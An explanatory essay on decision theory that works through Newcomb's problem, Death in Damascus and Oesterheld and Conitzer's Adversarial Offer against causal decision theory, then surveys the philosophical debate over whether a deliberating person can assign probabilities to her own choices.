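# Predicting one's own choices and being exploited by a better-informed predictor

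## Choosing when someone has already predicted the choice

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what her options will bring. In most of its standard cases, the uncertainty comes from something impersonal, such as the weather or a roulette wheel. A smaller group of cases involves a predictor, who forecast her choice before she made it and set the payoffs accordingly. Philosophers invented most of these cases, and some are fantastic, but a children's game is closely related to them.

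In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, with no payment on a draw, a player whose moves show no pattern gives her opponent a one-in-three chance of guessing the next one, and over many rounds neither side gains. But suppose he guesses right 40% of the time, splits his wrong guesses evenly between the other two moves, and always plays whatever beats the move he expects. He wins every round he guesses right, and of the rest he loses half and draws half. He therefore wins 40% of all rounds and loses 30%, earning an average of 10 cents a round, even though she knows all the rules and picks every move freely.

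Real players are about this predictable. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note that most people follow exploitable patterns in the game. They mention an online program that predicts a visitor's next move from her earlier moves and those of other visitors. By October 2020 the program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If its wrong guesses also fell evenly on the other two moves, it guessed right in roughly 45% of rounds. A visitor who thinks she is equally likely to make any of the three moves therefore predicts her next move less well than the program does.

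### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People have credences about the weather and about other people, and perhaps also about their own choices. An act credence is the probability a decision maker gives to the claim that she will choose a particular option. The expected value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the examples below, value is money, and a dollar won or lost matters equally to the decision maker however wealthy she is.

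The probabilities used to weight outcomes can depend on the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on whether he passes. Suppose that passing is worth $100 to him, that studying costs him $10 worth of effort, and that he has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Then studying has an expected value of 0.8 × $100 − $10 = $70, against $30 for not studying.

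But "the probability of passing if he studies" can mean either a conditional probability, which measures how strongly studying indicates that he will pass, or the probability that studying would cause him to pass. The two usually match, but not always. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Two theories of rational choice disagree about which probability to use.

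Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that a person should choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. For an option A and possible states of the world S, with v(A, S) for the value of doing A in state S, EDT ranks options by

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × v(A, S)

where Σ means "add up over all the states" and P(S | A), the probability of S given A, equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). The division fails when P(A) is zero, so the formula gives no value to an option that the decision maker is certain she will not take.

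Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a person should choose the option with the highest expected value when facts the choice cannot affect keep their present probabilities. In a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher David Lewis, the ranking is by

CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × v(A, S)

where the states S describe only what the act cannot affect, in enough detail to settle how the things she cares about depend on what she does. For the student, "he passes" is therefore not a suitable state, since studying affects it. Suitable ones are "he would pass either way" (0.3), "he would pass only if he studied" (0.5) and "he would fail either way" (0.2). With these, studying again comes out at $70 and not studying at $30. The theories agree about the student, as they do about nearly every ordinary decision.

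### Newcomb's problem

They disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and made it famous in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In his version, a being predicts people's choices and has never been wrong, as far as anyone knows. Later authors usually give a figure for the accuracy. The version here uses 99%, following Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*.

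A woman faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. She knows that a predictor has already forecast her choice, and that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
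| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An accuracy of 99% means here that, whichever option she takes, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. (This differs from saying that 99% of the forecasts of a given option come true, and neither claim entails the other, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out with credit to Isaac Levi.)

EDT weights each amount by the probability of the forecast given the act:

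One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking one box. With a 90% accurate predictor, Schmidtz and Wright calculate an expected value of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, since one box has the higher EDT value whenever the probability r of a correct prediction exceeds 0.5005.

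For CDT the forecast is a past event that nothing she does now can alter, so its probability must be the same in both calculations. Write p for her credence that the opaque box is full:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. CDT recommends both boxes.

The second calculation rests on an older and simpler principle, dominance. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state. In the table above, taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each column, and she is certainly in one column or the other, so it seems she should take both without working out any probabilities. But the student who refused to study also argued by dominance, so the principle must be restricted to certain states. Schmidtz and Wright show that the choice of states matters by relabelling the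 columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". The amounts are the same, but taking both is now worse in the first column ($1,000 against $1,000,000) and better in the second ($1,001,000 against nothing), so neither option dominates. Two-boxers can reply that a dominance argument works only with the original columns, because the chooser cannot influence what the predictor forecast, whereas whether the forecast was correct depends partly on what she does next.

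Nozick supported that reply with a parallel case. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is linked to a genetic tendency towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete instead would be evidence that Tom is his father and that Joe will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose his career for that reason, because nothing Joe does can change who his father is. By the same reasoning, leaving the $1,000 behind is evidence that there is money in the opaque box, but it doesn't change what the box contains.

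The case for taking one box rests on the expected values and on how people who act on them fare. Those who take one box nearly always get a million dollars, and those who take both nearly always get $1,000. If a theory of choice is meant to get the decision maker more of what she values, this record seems to count against CDT. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They say the one-boxer was lucky that the million was there, and would have got even more by taking the other box too. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a third theory that also recommends taking one box, reject that answer. They argue that the predictor pays for a predicted act, not for a particular way of reasoning, so anyone who can be relied on to take one box can get the million. The two-boxer can accept this and still hold that, once the boxes are in front of her, it is too late to become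 such a person.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide about evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, professional philosophers were still divided, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

Her beliefs about her own choice enter the CDT calculation through p. If her act credence in taking one box is q, then the opaque box is full with probability p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). If she is nearly sure that she will take one box, she is also nearly sure that the million is there, and she expects to do well whichever option she takes. But q changes the expected payoff of both options by the same amount, so the difference between them is still $1,000.

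### Death in Damascus

In another case, the choice depends entirely on the act credences. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) takes the case from an old story, versions of which date to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus only because their appointment was in Aleppo.

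Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death uses an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable forecasts, that lists a city and a time. The man dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Nothing he does now changes the entry, but staying would be strong evidence that it is Damascus, and leaving would be strong evidence that it is Aleppo.

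Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, attach amounts to the case. The man values his life at $1,000, the journey costs $1, and Death's forecast is never wrong. If he is 90% confident that he will stay, he must be 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. CDT holds that probability fixed while it compares the two cities:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

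So he should flee. If he is instead only 10% confident that he will stay, Death is probably bound for Aleppo, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, and he should stay. He should flee only if his credence in staying is above 0.5005. The threshold would be exactly 0.5 if the journey were free, as it is in the original story.

The next table gives CDT's expected values for both problems. The "first option" is taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus in the other.

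| Act credence in the first option | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: both boxes | Damascus: stay | Damascus: flee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $892,000 | $893,000 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500 | $499 |
| 0.1 | $108,000 | $109,000 | $900 | $99 |

The payoffs explain the difference. Taking both boxes is better by the same amount under either forecast, so her choice doesn't depend on which forecast she thinks is more likely. In the Damascus case, the better city depends on the forecast, so the man has to estimate which city the book names. His best guide is his self-forecast, the whole set of his act credences.

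CDT also recommends against whichever option he expects to take. Armendt (2019) describes this instability in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. While the man believes that the book names Damascus, he prefers Aleppo. When he notices that he is about to leave for Aleppo, he comes to think that the book names Aleppo, and then he prefers Damascus. Neither option is ratifiable, meaning that neither is still best by CDT's standard once he supposes that he will choose it. EDT avoids this instability. Given a perfect forecast, he dies in either city, so EDT recommends staying and saving the dollar.

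The predictor makes no money in Death in Damascus or in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets less than she might have, but she loses nothing to anybody. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that a causal decision theorist who realises that the opaque box will be empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. The opponent at rock-paper-scissors does make money, at 10 cents a round, and his only advantage is that he predicts the other player somewhat better than she predicts herself. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller fills boxes according to her prediction of what the buyer will do, then offers them for sale. The seller profits from her prediction as the rock-paper-scissors opponent does, and the payoffs are structured much like those in Damascus. The offer raises a question that Newcomb's problem leaves open, which is whether a predictor can still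 profit from what a decision maker believes, or fails to know, about her own choice when she knows all the rules and is free to walk away.

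## An offer that makes money from a predictable buyer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her to leave. His predictions are right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows all of this except what he predicted, and she has no coin or other randomising device whose result he couldn't predict.

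| Seller's forecast | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | nothing | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | nothing |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Suppose she buys a box. With probability 0.75 the seller foresaw that purchase and left the box empty. With probability 0.25 he expected something else, and the box holds $3. He collects $1 and gives up 75 cents on average:

Seller's average gain per sale = $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

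The buyer loses the same 25 cents. She could have kept it by buying neither box, which costs nothing.

### Why causal decision theory recommends buying

Her choice today can't change what the seller put in the boxes yesterday. Under CDT, the value of buying a box is therefore $3 times the probability that it holds money, minus the $1 price, where the probability is the one she assigns before taking her own purchase into account. So a box is worth buying if that probability is greater than one in three.

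Write p1, p2 and p0 for her credences that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 is full unless he forecast box 1, so its probability of being full is p0 + p2. For box 2 the probability is p0 + p1. Adding the two gives

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below one half, so at least one box has an even chance or better of holding $3. CDT values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more above its price. Refusing is worth nothing, so CDT recommends a purchase whatever she believes about the forecast.

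Less formally, the two boxes together always hold at least $3 and cost $2, so she would make at least $1 if the seller let her buy both. He lets her buy only one, but on average a box still holds at least 50 cents more than it costs.

The proof does not use the seller's accuracy. It determines how much he earns, but she values the better box at 50 cents or more however accurate he is. Even if she were certain that he is never wrong, and so would keep her whole dollar at every sale, CDT would still recommend buying.

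### The box she expects to leave

Which box CDT recommends depends on her self-forecast. Suppose she is sure that she will buy one of them, with an act credence of c in box 1 and 1 − c in box 2, and suppose that a wrong forecast always names the other box. Box 1 is full if the seller forecast box 2. He did so with probability 0.25 if she is going to buy box 1, and with probability 0.75 if she is going to buy box 2. So, by her lights,

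Probability that box 1 is full = 0.25c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.75 − 0.5c

Probability that box 2 is full = 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

Multiplying by $3 and subtracting the price gives the CDT values:

Box 1: $1.25 − $1.50c

Box 2: −$0.25 + $1.50c

| Her credence c that she will buy box 1 | CDT value of box 1 | CDT value of box 2 | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −$0.10 | $1.10 | box 2 |
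| 0.7 | $0.20 | $0.80 | box 2 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | either box |
| 0.3 | $0.80 | $0.20 | box 1 |
| 0.1 | $1.10 | −$0.10 | box 1 |

In every row, the two values add up to $1, and CDT favours the box she thinks she is less likely to buy. Buying either box actually loses 25 cents on average. Her prediction of her own choice determines which box she buys and how good she thinks the deal is, but not how much she loses on average.

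The top row shows where the buyer's calculation goes wrong from the seller's point of view. She thinks box 2 is full with probability 0.70. Nearly all of that, 0.675, comes from cases in which she buys box 1 and the seller predicted it (0.9 × 0.75). The other 0.025 comes from cases in which she buys box 2 and he was mistaken (0.1 × 0.25). Once she has bought box 2, the box 1 cases are ruled out, and the chance that box 2 is full falls to 0.025 out of 0.1, or one in four. She has paid $1 for a box whose contents she valued at $2.10 and now values at 75 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she agrees with the seller's view of the deal as soon as she has paid, and that she could have known beforehand that she would.

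Expecting to refuse doesn't help either. Suppose she is certain that she will walk away, and the seller's mistakes about people who walk away are split equally between the two boxes. Each box is then full with probability 0.875, and under CDT the expected value of each is $1.625 above its price, so CDT favors buying a box over leaving. None of her three options is therefore ratifiable.

The analysis above applies CDT to whatever credences the buyer holds when she starts to think about the offer. This is orthodox CDT, which some causal decision theorists reject. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version on which an option must still have the highest expected value at the moment of choice. On that version, the buyer cannot rationally settle on either box. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying one is right.

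### How little accuracy the seller needs

The scheme works even if the seller is right far less often than three times in four, as long as he does better than chance. Suppose he is right with probability 1/2 + e and puts X dollars, instead of $3, in any box he expects her to leave. The better box has at least an even chance of being full, so CDT values buying it at X/2 − 1 or more. Her average result is (1/2 − e)X − 1. The first amount is positive if X is more than $2, and the second is negative if X is less than $2/(1 − 2e). If the prize is between those limits, a CDT buyer will pay for a box that loses her money on average.

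At 75% accuracy the prize can be anything between $2 and $4. At 55%, where e = 0.05, the upper limit falls to about $2.22. A prize of $2.10 will do:

What CDT expects from the better box: at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = +$0.05

What she gets on average: 0.45 × $2.10 − $1 = −$0.055

At 51% accuracy, the seller still has a narrow range to work with, from $2 to about $2.04. This range disappears only if his forecasts are no better than tossing a coin.

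The $3 prize is larger than the seller needs to offer. With a prize of $2.01 and the original 75% accuracy, CDT still recommends buying, by a margin of half a cent, and the seller's average gain rises from 25 cents to almost 50 cents a sale. With the same prize and 55% accuracy, he makes about 9.5 cents a sale on average.

### Why other theories decline, and how the case differs from Newcomb's problem

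Under EDT, the value of buying a box depends on how likely it is to be full given that she buys it. In the original offer this probability is 0.25 for either box, so buying is worth −$0.25, refusing is worth nothing, and she should refuse. The act credences that mattered so much in the table don't enter the formula, because it evaluates each purchase on the supposition that she makes it.

Functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend, also recommends declining the offer, but for a different reason. A buyer who follows it considers what would be true if her way of deciding produced a given answer. A good forecaster's prediction depends on that way of deciding, so when she supposes that it produces "buy box 1", she also supposes that the seller probably predicted this and left box 1 empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's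 problem would also recommend declining.

A causal decision theorist can object that someone who declines passes up a sure profit of $2 if the seller foresaw the refusal, because both boxes then hold $3. That is true, and it resembles the complaint that a one-boxer passes up $1,000. But the seller fills both boxes only for people he expects to refuse, so someone who reasons her way to a purchase is much less likely to find both full.

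In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent ends up with $1,000 where others get $1 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that such low earnings prove little. For any theory of choice, one can imagine a problem that pays people for following a rival theory, so that followers of the original theory earn less through no fault in their reasoning. The Adversarial Offer differs from such problems because the buyer hands over money even though she is free to leave with what she has.

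The Adversarial Offer also differs from Newcomb's problem in that it makes money for whoever sets it up. If many buyers followed orthodox CDT, anyone able to predict their choices would have a reason to make the offer. Newcomb's problem would cost its organizer a fortune, so a two-boxer may not worry about missing out on the million because she expects that nobody will ever offer her the boxes.

### Related cases

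The Frustrater, from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, is the closest published forerunner. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. He put all of it in B if he expected her to take A, all of it in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The CDT values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet agents who take a box usually find it empty. The arithmetic is the same as in the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a price, which turns a disappointing gain into a loss and gives the money to another party.

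Spencer and Wells also describe an everyday case with the same structure but no predictor. A commuter can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. On any given day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower. She thinks other commuters reason much as she does, so her choice of a highway is a sign that it will be jammed.

They use a further case to answer the two-boxer's standard excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality. Consistent one-boxers, they say, nearly always choose in a room containing more than $1,000,000, and consistent two-boxers in a room containing $1,000, so the difference in their winnings comes from how much money is in the room. In the new case, an agent must press a white or a black button with either hand. A predictor has put $100 behind the button he expected her not to press. Using the right hand earns a $5 bonus, but he predicts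 right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed ones with only 50%. Whichever button she presses, she gets $5 more by using her right hand than she would by using her left. But right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50, even though everybody chooses in a room containing exactly $105.

The excuse fails for the Adversarial Offer too. Whatever the seller forecast, refusing yields nothing and at least one box yields a $2 profit. A buyer who loses her dollar could have bought a full box but chose the other one. Some theorists accept that the excuse fails for the Frustrater but still want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to hold both views.

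Other versions add a second decision. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer lets the agent choose between a sure $35 and a room where she will face the Frustrater. If she knows that she always follows CDT, she takes the $35, although an envelope in that room contains $40.

Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a game show in which a 99% accurate brain scan predicts which of two boxes a contestant will take, and $1,000,000 is put in the other. Before choosing, she may accept a free $1,000, which affects neither her eventual choice nor the boxes' contents. CDT values accepting at about $11,000, the $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. It values immediately taking one or other of the boxes at roughly $500,000 or more, so it recommends turning down the free money.

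Stuart Armstrong independently described a similar game on an online forum before Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper appeared. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor has predicted her answer correctly, she loses one unit and plays again. If he was wrong, she wins three units and the game ends. Whatever probabilities she assigns to his possible predictions, one answer seems to have at least an even chance of winning, so a CDT player values another round at one unit or more. She therefore keeps playing, and against a perfect predictor she keeps losing forever.

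### Could anyone predict well enough?

A defender of CDT may object that no seller could make these forecasts. If people who follow CDT are impossible to predict, the seller cannot exploit them. But in the general form of the offer, the seller only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss, so this defence works only if the buyer is completely unpredictable to him.

Most people are not that predictable. As of October 2020, the rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite had apparently predicted roughly 45% of its visitors' moves, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A seller with that accuracy could profit from a version of the offer with three boxes, in which he puts $1.60 in each of the two he expects the buyer to leave. Her probabilities that each box is full add up to at least 2, so she must consider at least one box two-thirds likely or more to be full. Under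 CDT, she values that box at about 7 cents or more above its $1 price. But the box she buys is full only 55% of the time, so she loses 12 cents on average.

The record is limited evidence because the program can learn from a visitor's earlier moves, whereas the seller may have only one sale to make. The visitors also presumably had little at stake, and nobody checked how many were trying to follow CDT.

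*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the objection some support. Neal argues that a modestly accurate predictor for Newcomb's problem could exist today. It would sort participants into categories by their histories and the results of an examination, then rely on how earlier members of each category chose. But he denies that this method would work for "Newcomb insurance", a variant in which the participant takes one box or two and then bets on whether the prediction was right. In this variant, as in the Adversarial Offer, leaning towards a choice can be a reason to switch. The predictor would need records from people who knew about the bet, and if it changed the payoffs to suit the accuracy it could reach, people might respond in a way that lowered that accuracy again. Neal allows that the process could end with predictions no better than chance, and says that the outcome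 may differ between populations.

The same could happen to a seller who relied on past sales, since his customers would know how he was using the records. But rock-paper-scissors players also know that their opponent is looking for patterns, and the program still beat them. So the objection looks weak for ordinary people, though the program's record doesn't show how large an edge a seller could keep.

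Some buyers could not avoid being predicted, even in principle. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. The seller has read its source code and can run it to see what it buys. Anyone who says that a true follower of CDT must be unpredictable has to conclude that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find hard to accept. Deciding by coin toss would protect a buyer, but a follower of orthodox CDT never strictly prefers to do so.

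Orthodox CDT can help the seller predict the buyer's choice, because it recommends box 2 to anyone whose credence in buying box 1 is above one half. A seller who knew that the buyer followed the theory and was 90% sure she would buy box 1 could leave box 2 empty and wait for her to buy it. She would lose the full dollar. Her self-forecast would also be badly wrong, because under the theory, her confidence that she would buy box 1 is a reason to buy box 2.

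## Whether a person can assign probabilities to her own options while deciding

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer chooses a box using her credence c that she will buy box 1. Some philosophers deny that a person can have credences about a choice she is still making. Isaac Levi defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Wolfgang Spohn had argued for it in 1977, finding it absurd to attribute to someone probabilities for things she can bring about as she pleases. If they are right, the buyer cannot fill in the table of CDT values for the two boxes, and it is no longer clear that CDT requires her to buy either one.

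The crowding-out thesis covers only the options a person is choosing among now. As Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Levi lets her predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. The thesis limits only what she can believe about herself, so other people, including the seller, may still predict her choices. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes this thesis from the stronger claim that nobody could always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and her situation and even if her decisions involved no chance. That claim might protect the buyer by limiting the seller's ability to predict her.

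### No certainty, no probability, or no use

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek argues against the thesis using the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. On the weak version, while she is choosing, she can't be certain that she will order the red or certain that she won't. On the strong version, she can't assign any probability to ordering the red, so she can't be two-thirds confident that she will. On a third version, she can be two-thirds confident, but that confidence plays no part in her choice.

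Levi holds all three in some form. His weak version requires each option to remain a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything she is certain of. This is slightly different from having a probability above zero. For example, a fair coin tossed forever comes up heads half the time with probability 1, but other long-run frequencies remain possible. He also thinks that she should not assign probabilities to her options, though he denies ever having called such probabilities incoherent. He accepts that a person can have them but considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

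The weak version makes little difference to the Adversarial Offer, because it rules out only c = 0 and c = 1, and CDT recommends buying a box for every value in between. The other two versions matter more, because the buyer needs c to work out the odds on each box. She cannot do this if she has no value for c, or if she has one but cannot use it.

### Betting on one's own act

The best-known arguments for the strong version start from a link between credences and bets. Suppose a person is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate is the ratio of price to prize, 0.45, and that is her credence in rain. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that a person's credence in her own act would have to show up as a betting rate for that act, but no such rate exists because her willingness to bet on her own act depends on the net gain (the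 prize minus the price) and not on the ratio.

Suppose staying in is worth $4 more to her than going out. Someone offers her a $10 bet that pays $15 if she goes out. The net gain of $5 is more than the $4 she gives up by going out, so she takes the bet and goes out. A $4 bet that pays $6 if she goes out has the same ratio of price to payout, but its net gain of $2 is less than the $4 she would give up, so she turns it down.

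Rabinowicz replies that she takes the first bet only because she is certain that she will then go out. If she had any real doubt about going out, she might refuse the bet for fear of losing her $10. Her certainty would have to come from being sure that she will act rationally, but the weak version does not allow her to be sure of this if she can work out what the rational act is. So the argument for the strong version relies on a certainty that the weak version rules out.

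A more modest argument avoids this problem by assuming only that she thinks it likely that she would take the bet and go out. The offer then raises her probability of going out, so her response to it can't measure the probability she had before. Rabinowicz objects that this argument would also rule out credences about later choices, which Levi wants to keep. A bet offered today on what she will do next week would change her probability for next week in the same way. One could suppose that she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it, so that it can't influence her next week, but she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

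Rabinowicz concedes that if credences are betting rates, a deliberating person has none for her own options. But he and Hájek both deny that credences are betting rates. Hájek gives the example of falling asleep. Every evening he is highly confident that he will fall asleep that night. If a million dollars depended on it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. That does not show that he had no credence about sleeping before anyone offered him the bet.

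Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not affect her motives. She agrees to a price and a prize, but the other party decides later whether she has to buy the bet or sell it. Since she doesn't know which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason to go out or to stay in. Suppose she judges it by its worst case, the prize is $10 and her credence in going out is 0.7. Then she will accept only a price of $7. On average, she would lose a dollar at $6 if she had to sell, and a dollar at $8 if she had to buy. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about the other side's plans, but the arrangement still shows that a credence in one's own act could have some connection with betting.

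### Levi's argument from empty advice

Levi's own argument also uses a bet, but it turns on what rules of rational choice are for:

1. An option is open to a person only if she isn't certain that she won't choose it.
2. Suppose that she prefers option a to option b, has credences in both, and would bet at those credences. If someone offers her a bet on a, she does best to take it and choose a, at any price up to the full prize. So her betting rate for a, and with it her credence in a, is 1.
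3. She is then certain that she won't choose b, so b is not open to her.
4. A person with act credences therefore has no open options except the best ones, and the rules of choice never rule anything out for her.
5. The rules ought to rule something out at least sometimes, so she should have no act credences.

Rabinowicz objects that the second step shows only that she would accept the package of taking the bet and choosing option a, not that she would take the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes.

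Levi answers that such doubts cannot arise in his case. The package is one of her options, and seeing something as an option means being certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If the bet were really separate from the package, she would no longer be deciding between a and b, so there would be no deliberation to crowd out prediction.

Levi seems right about the package. Her willingness to take it at any price up to the prize shows that she prefers a, but not how likely she thought she was to choose it. Levi agrees that the betting rate in this setting does not reveal a degree of belief. He infers that act credences lack the function that makes credences worth having, whereas Rabinowicz infers that bets are a poor way to measure them. The argument about the package is compatible with either inference, so it gives little support to Levi's.

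Hájek's objections are stronger because they hold even if Levi is right about the bet. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself is rarely that good. Even if she is certain, she may be deliberating because she has not yet worked out which option is rational. Hájek also questions Levi's notion of an open option. A diner who is certain that she will order the red is still able to order the white, and a rule that ranks the white as worse is still informative to her.

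### Freedom and evidence about oneself

A different argument appeals to agency. In a version that Hájek takes from Jennie Louise, a person deliberating about an act presupposes that the act is up to her, but to predict it she must presuppose that she is merely an object in the world, subject to causes outside her control. Nobody can coherently presuppose both, so she can't predict her act while she deliberates about it.

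Hájek rejects the second premise because it would apply equally to onlookers. A friend who predicts from her tastes and reasons that she will order the red is not denying that she is an agent. Huw Price argues instead that a deliberator has no evidence, from her own point of view, about how she will choose. But she usually remembers what she chose before, and she may notice a slight leaning that nobody else can detect. Hájek also imagines someone who works out probabilities for what a certain person will choose, and then discovers that she is that person. It would be odd if she no longer had those probabilities once she found out.

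Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that ordering wine is too easy a case. Following Berislav Marušić, she considers someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Going by that record, she should expect to give up, which makes it hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. A second runner never gives up but needs a place in the race, which she has a 30% chance of winning in a lottery. Unlike winning the lottery, not giving up is something the first runner can decide to do. If she treats giving up as a matter of chance, like losing the lottery, she is wrong about what is up to her and may bring about her own failure. A bookmaker can treat the two runners alike because he is not deciding what to do.

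Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out, though she leaves open exactly how. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, needs to know how hard it is so that she can arrange some support. Vavova therefore does not conclude that the first runner lacks a credence. She suggests, among other things, that the runner may be more confident of succeeding than the 30% chance would warrant, because the matter is up to her. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds some merit in the agency arguments but no case for a blanket ban on using self-prediction in deliberation.

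Hájek's paper doesn't answer the runner's puzzle, but the puzzle doesn't help the buyer much. Vavova limits her claim to acts that are hard to carry out, and buying a box takes no willpower. If the buyer did discount her own record because the choice was up to her, she might predict her choice less accurately than the seller does.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn's simplest argument doesn't involve bets. A person chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes an act depends on what she thinks it will lead to and how much she wants those results. The probability that she will do it doesn't affect her choice. Nobody could infer that probability from her choices or preferences, so a model of her decision should leave it out.

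Rabinowicz answers that a credence may be harmless even if it is useless. If the diner had good evidence this morning that she would order the red, she still has it at dinner, and starting to deliberate gives her no reason to drop her conclusion. The credence may also save her effort, since she needn't think for long about an unattractive option she will almost certainly not take. In Death in Damascus, her credence also affects which option looks better.

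This last point is the most serious for Spohn. His premise holds for decisions such as whether to take an umbrella, where the weather is independent of the choice, but it fails when CDT is applied to decisions involving a predictor. As Hájek points out, people whose acts are correlated with the state of the world, like the man in Damascus, can't assign CDT values to their options unless they have act credences.

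James Joyce, who replied to Levi in 2002, accepts part of Spohn's premise. He says that it is always fallacious to argue from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", and that an act's probability must not be used to calculate its expected utility (quoted in Liu and Price, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, 2019). He still allows credences about one's own acts because he thinks any adequate account of how a decision causes an act must include them.

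The Adversarial Offer is a somewhat difficult case for Joyce's restriction. The credence c does not appear in CDT's formula, but it determines the probabilities of the seller's possible forecasts, which do appear there. A buyer who thinks "I will probably buy box 1, so I should buy box 2" is using her leaning as evidence about what the boxes contain, so she is not simply committing the fallacy. But she is still treating the probability that she will buy box 1 as a reason not to buy it.

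### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that the two sides often mean different things by "credence". Frank Ramsey, who worked out the modern theory of credence in 1926, defined it by the gambles a person would accept. Suppose someone offers her a gamble on whether she will accept another gamble. This only adds a sum of money to one of her options, so her response shows what she prefers, not what she believes she will do. The thesis that she cannot assign probabilities to her own options while deciding is therefore true of credences in Ramsey's sense. But suppose her phone keeps up-to-date probabilities for her acts, based on her past purchases and restaurant bookings. If her credences include the phone's figures wherever she has none of her own, the thesis is false.

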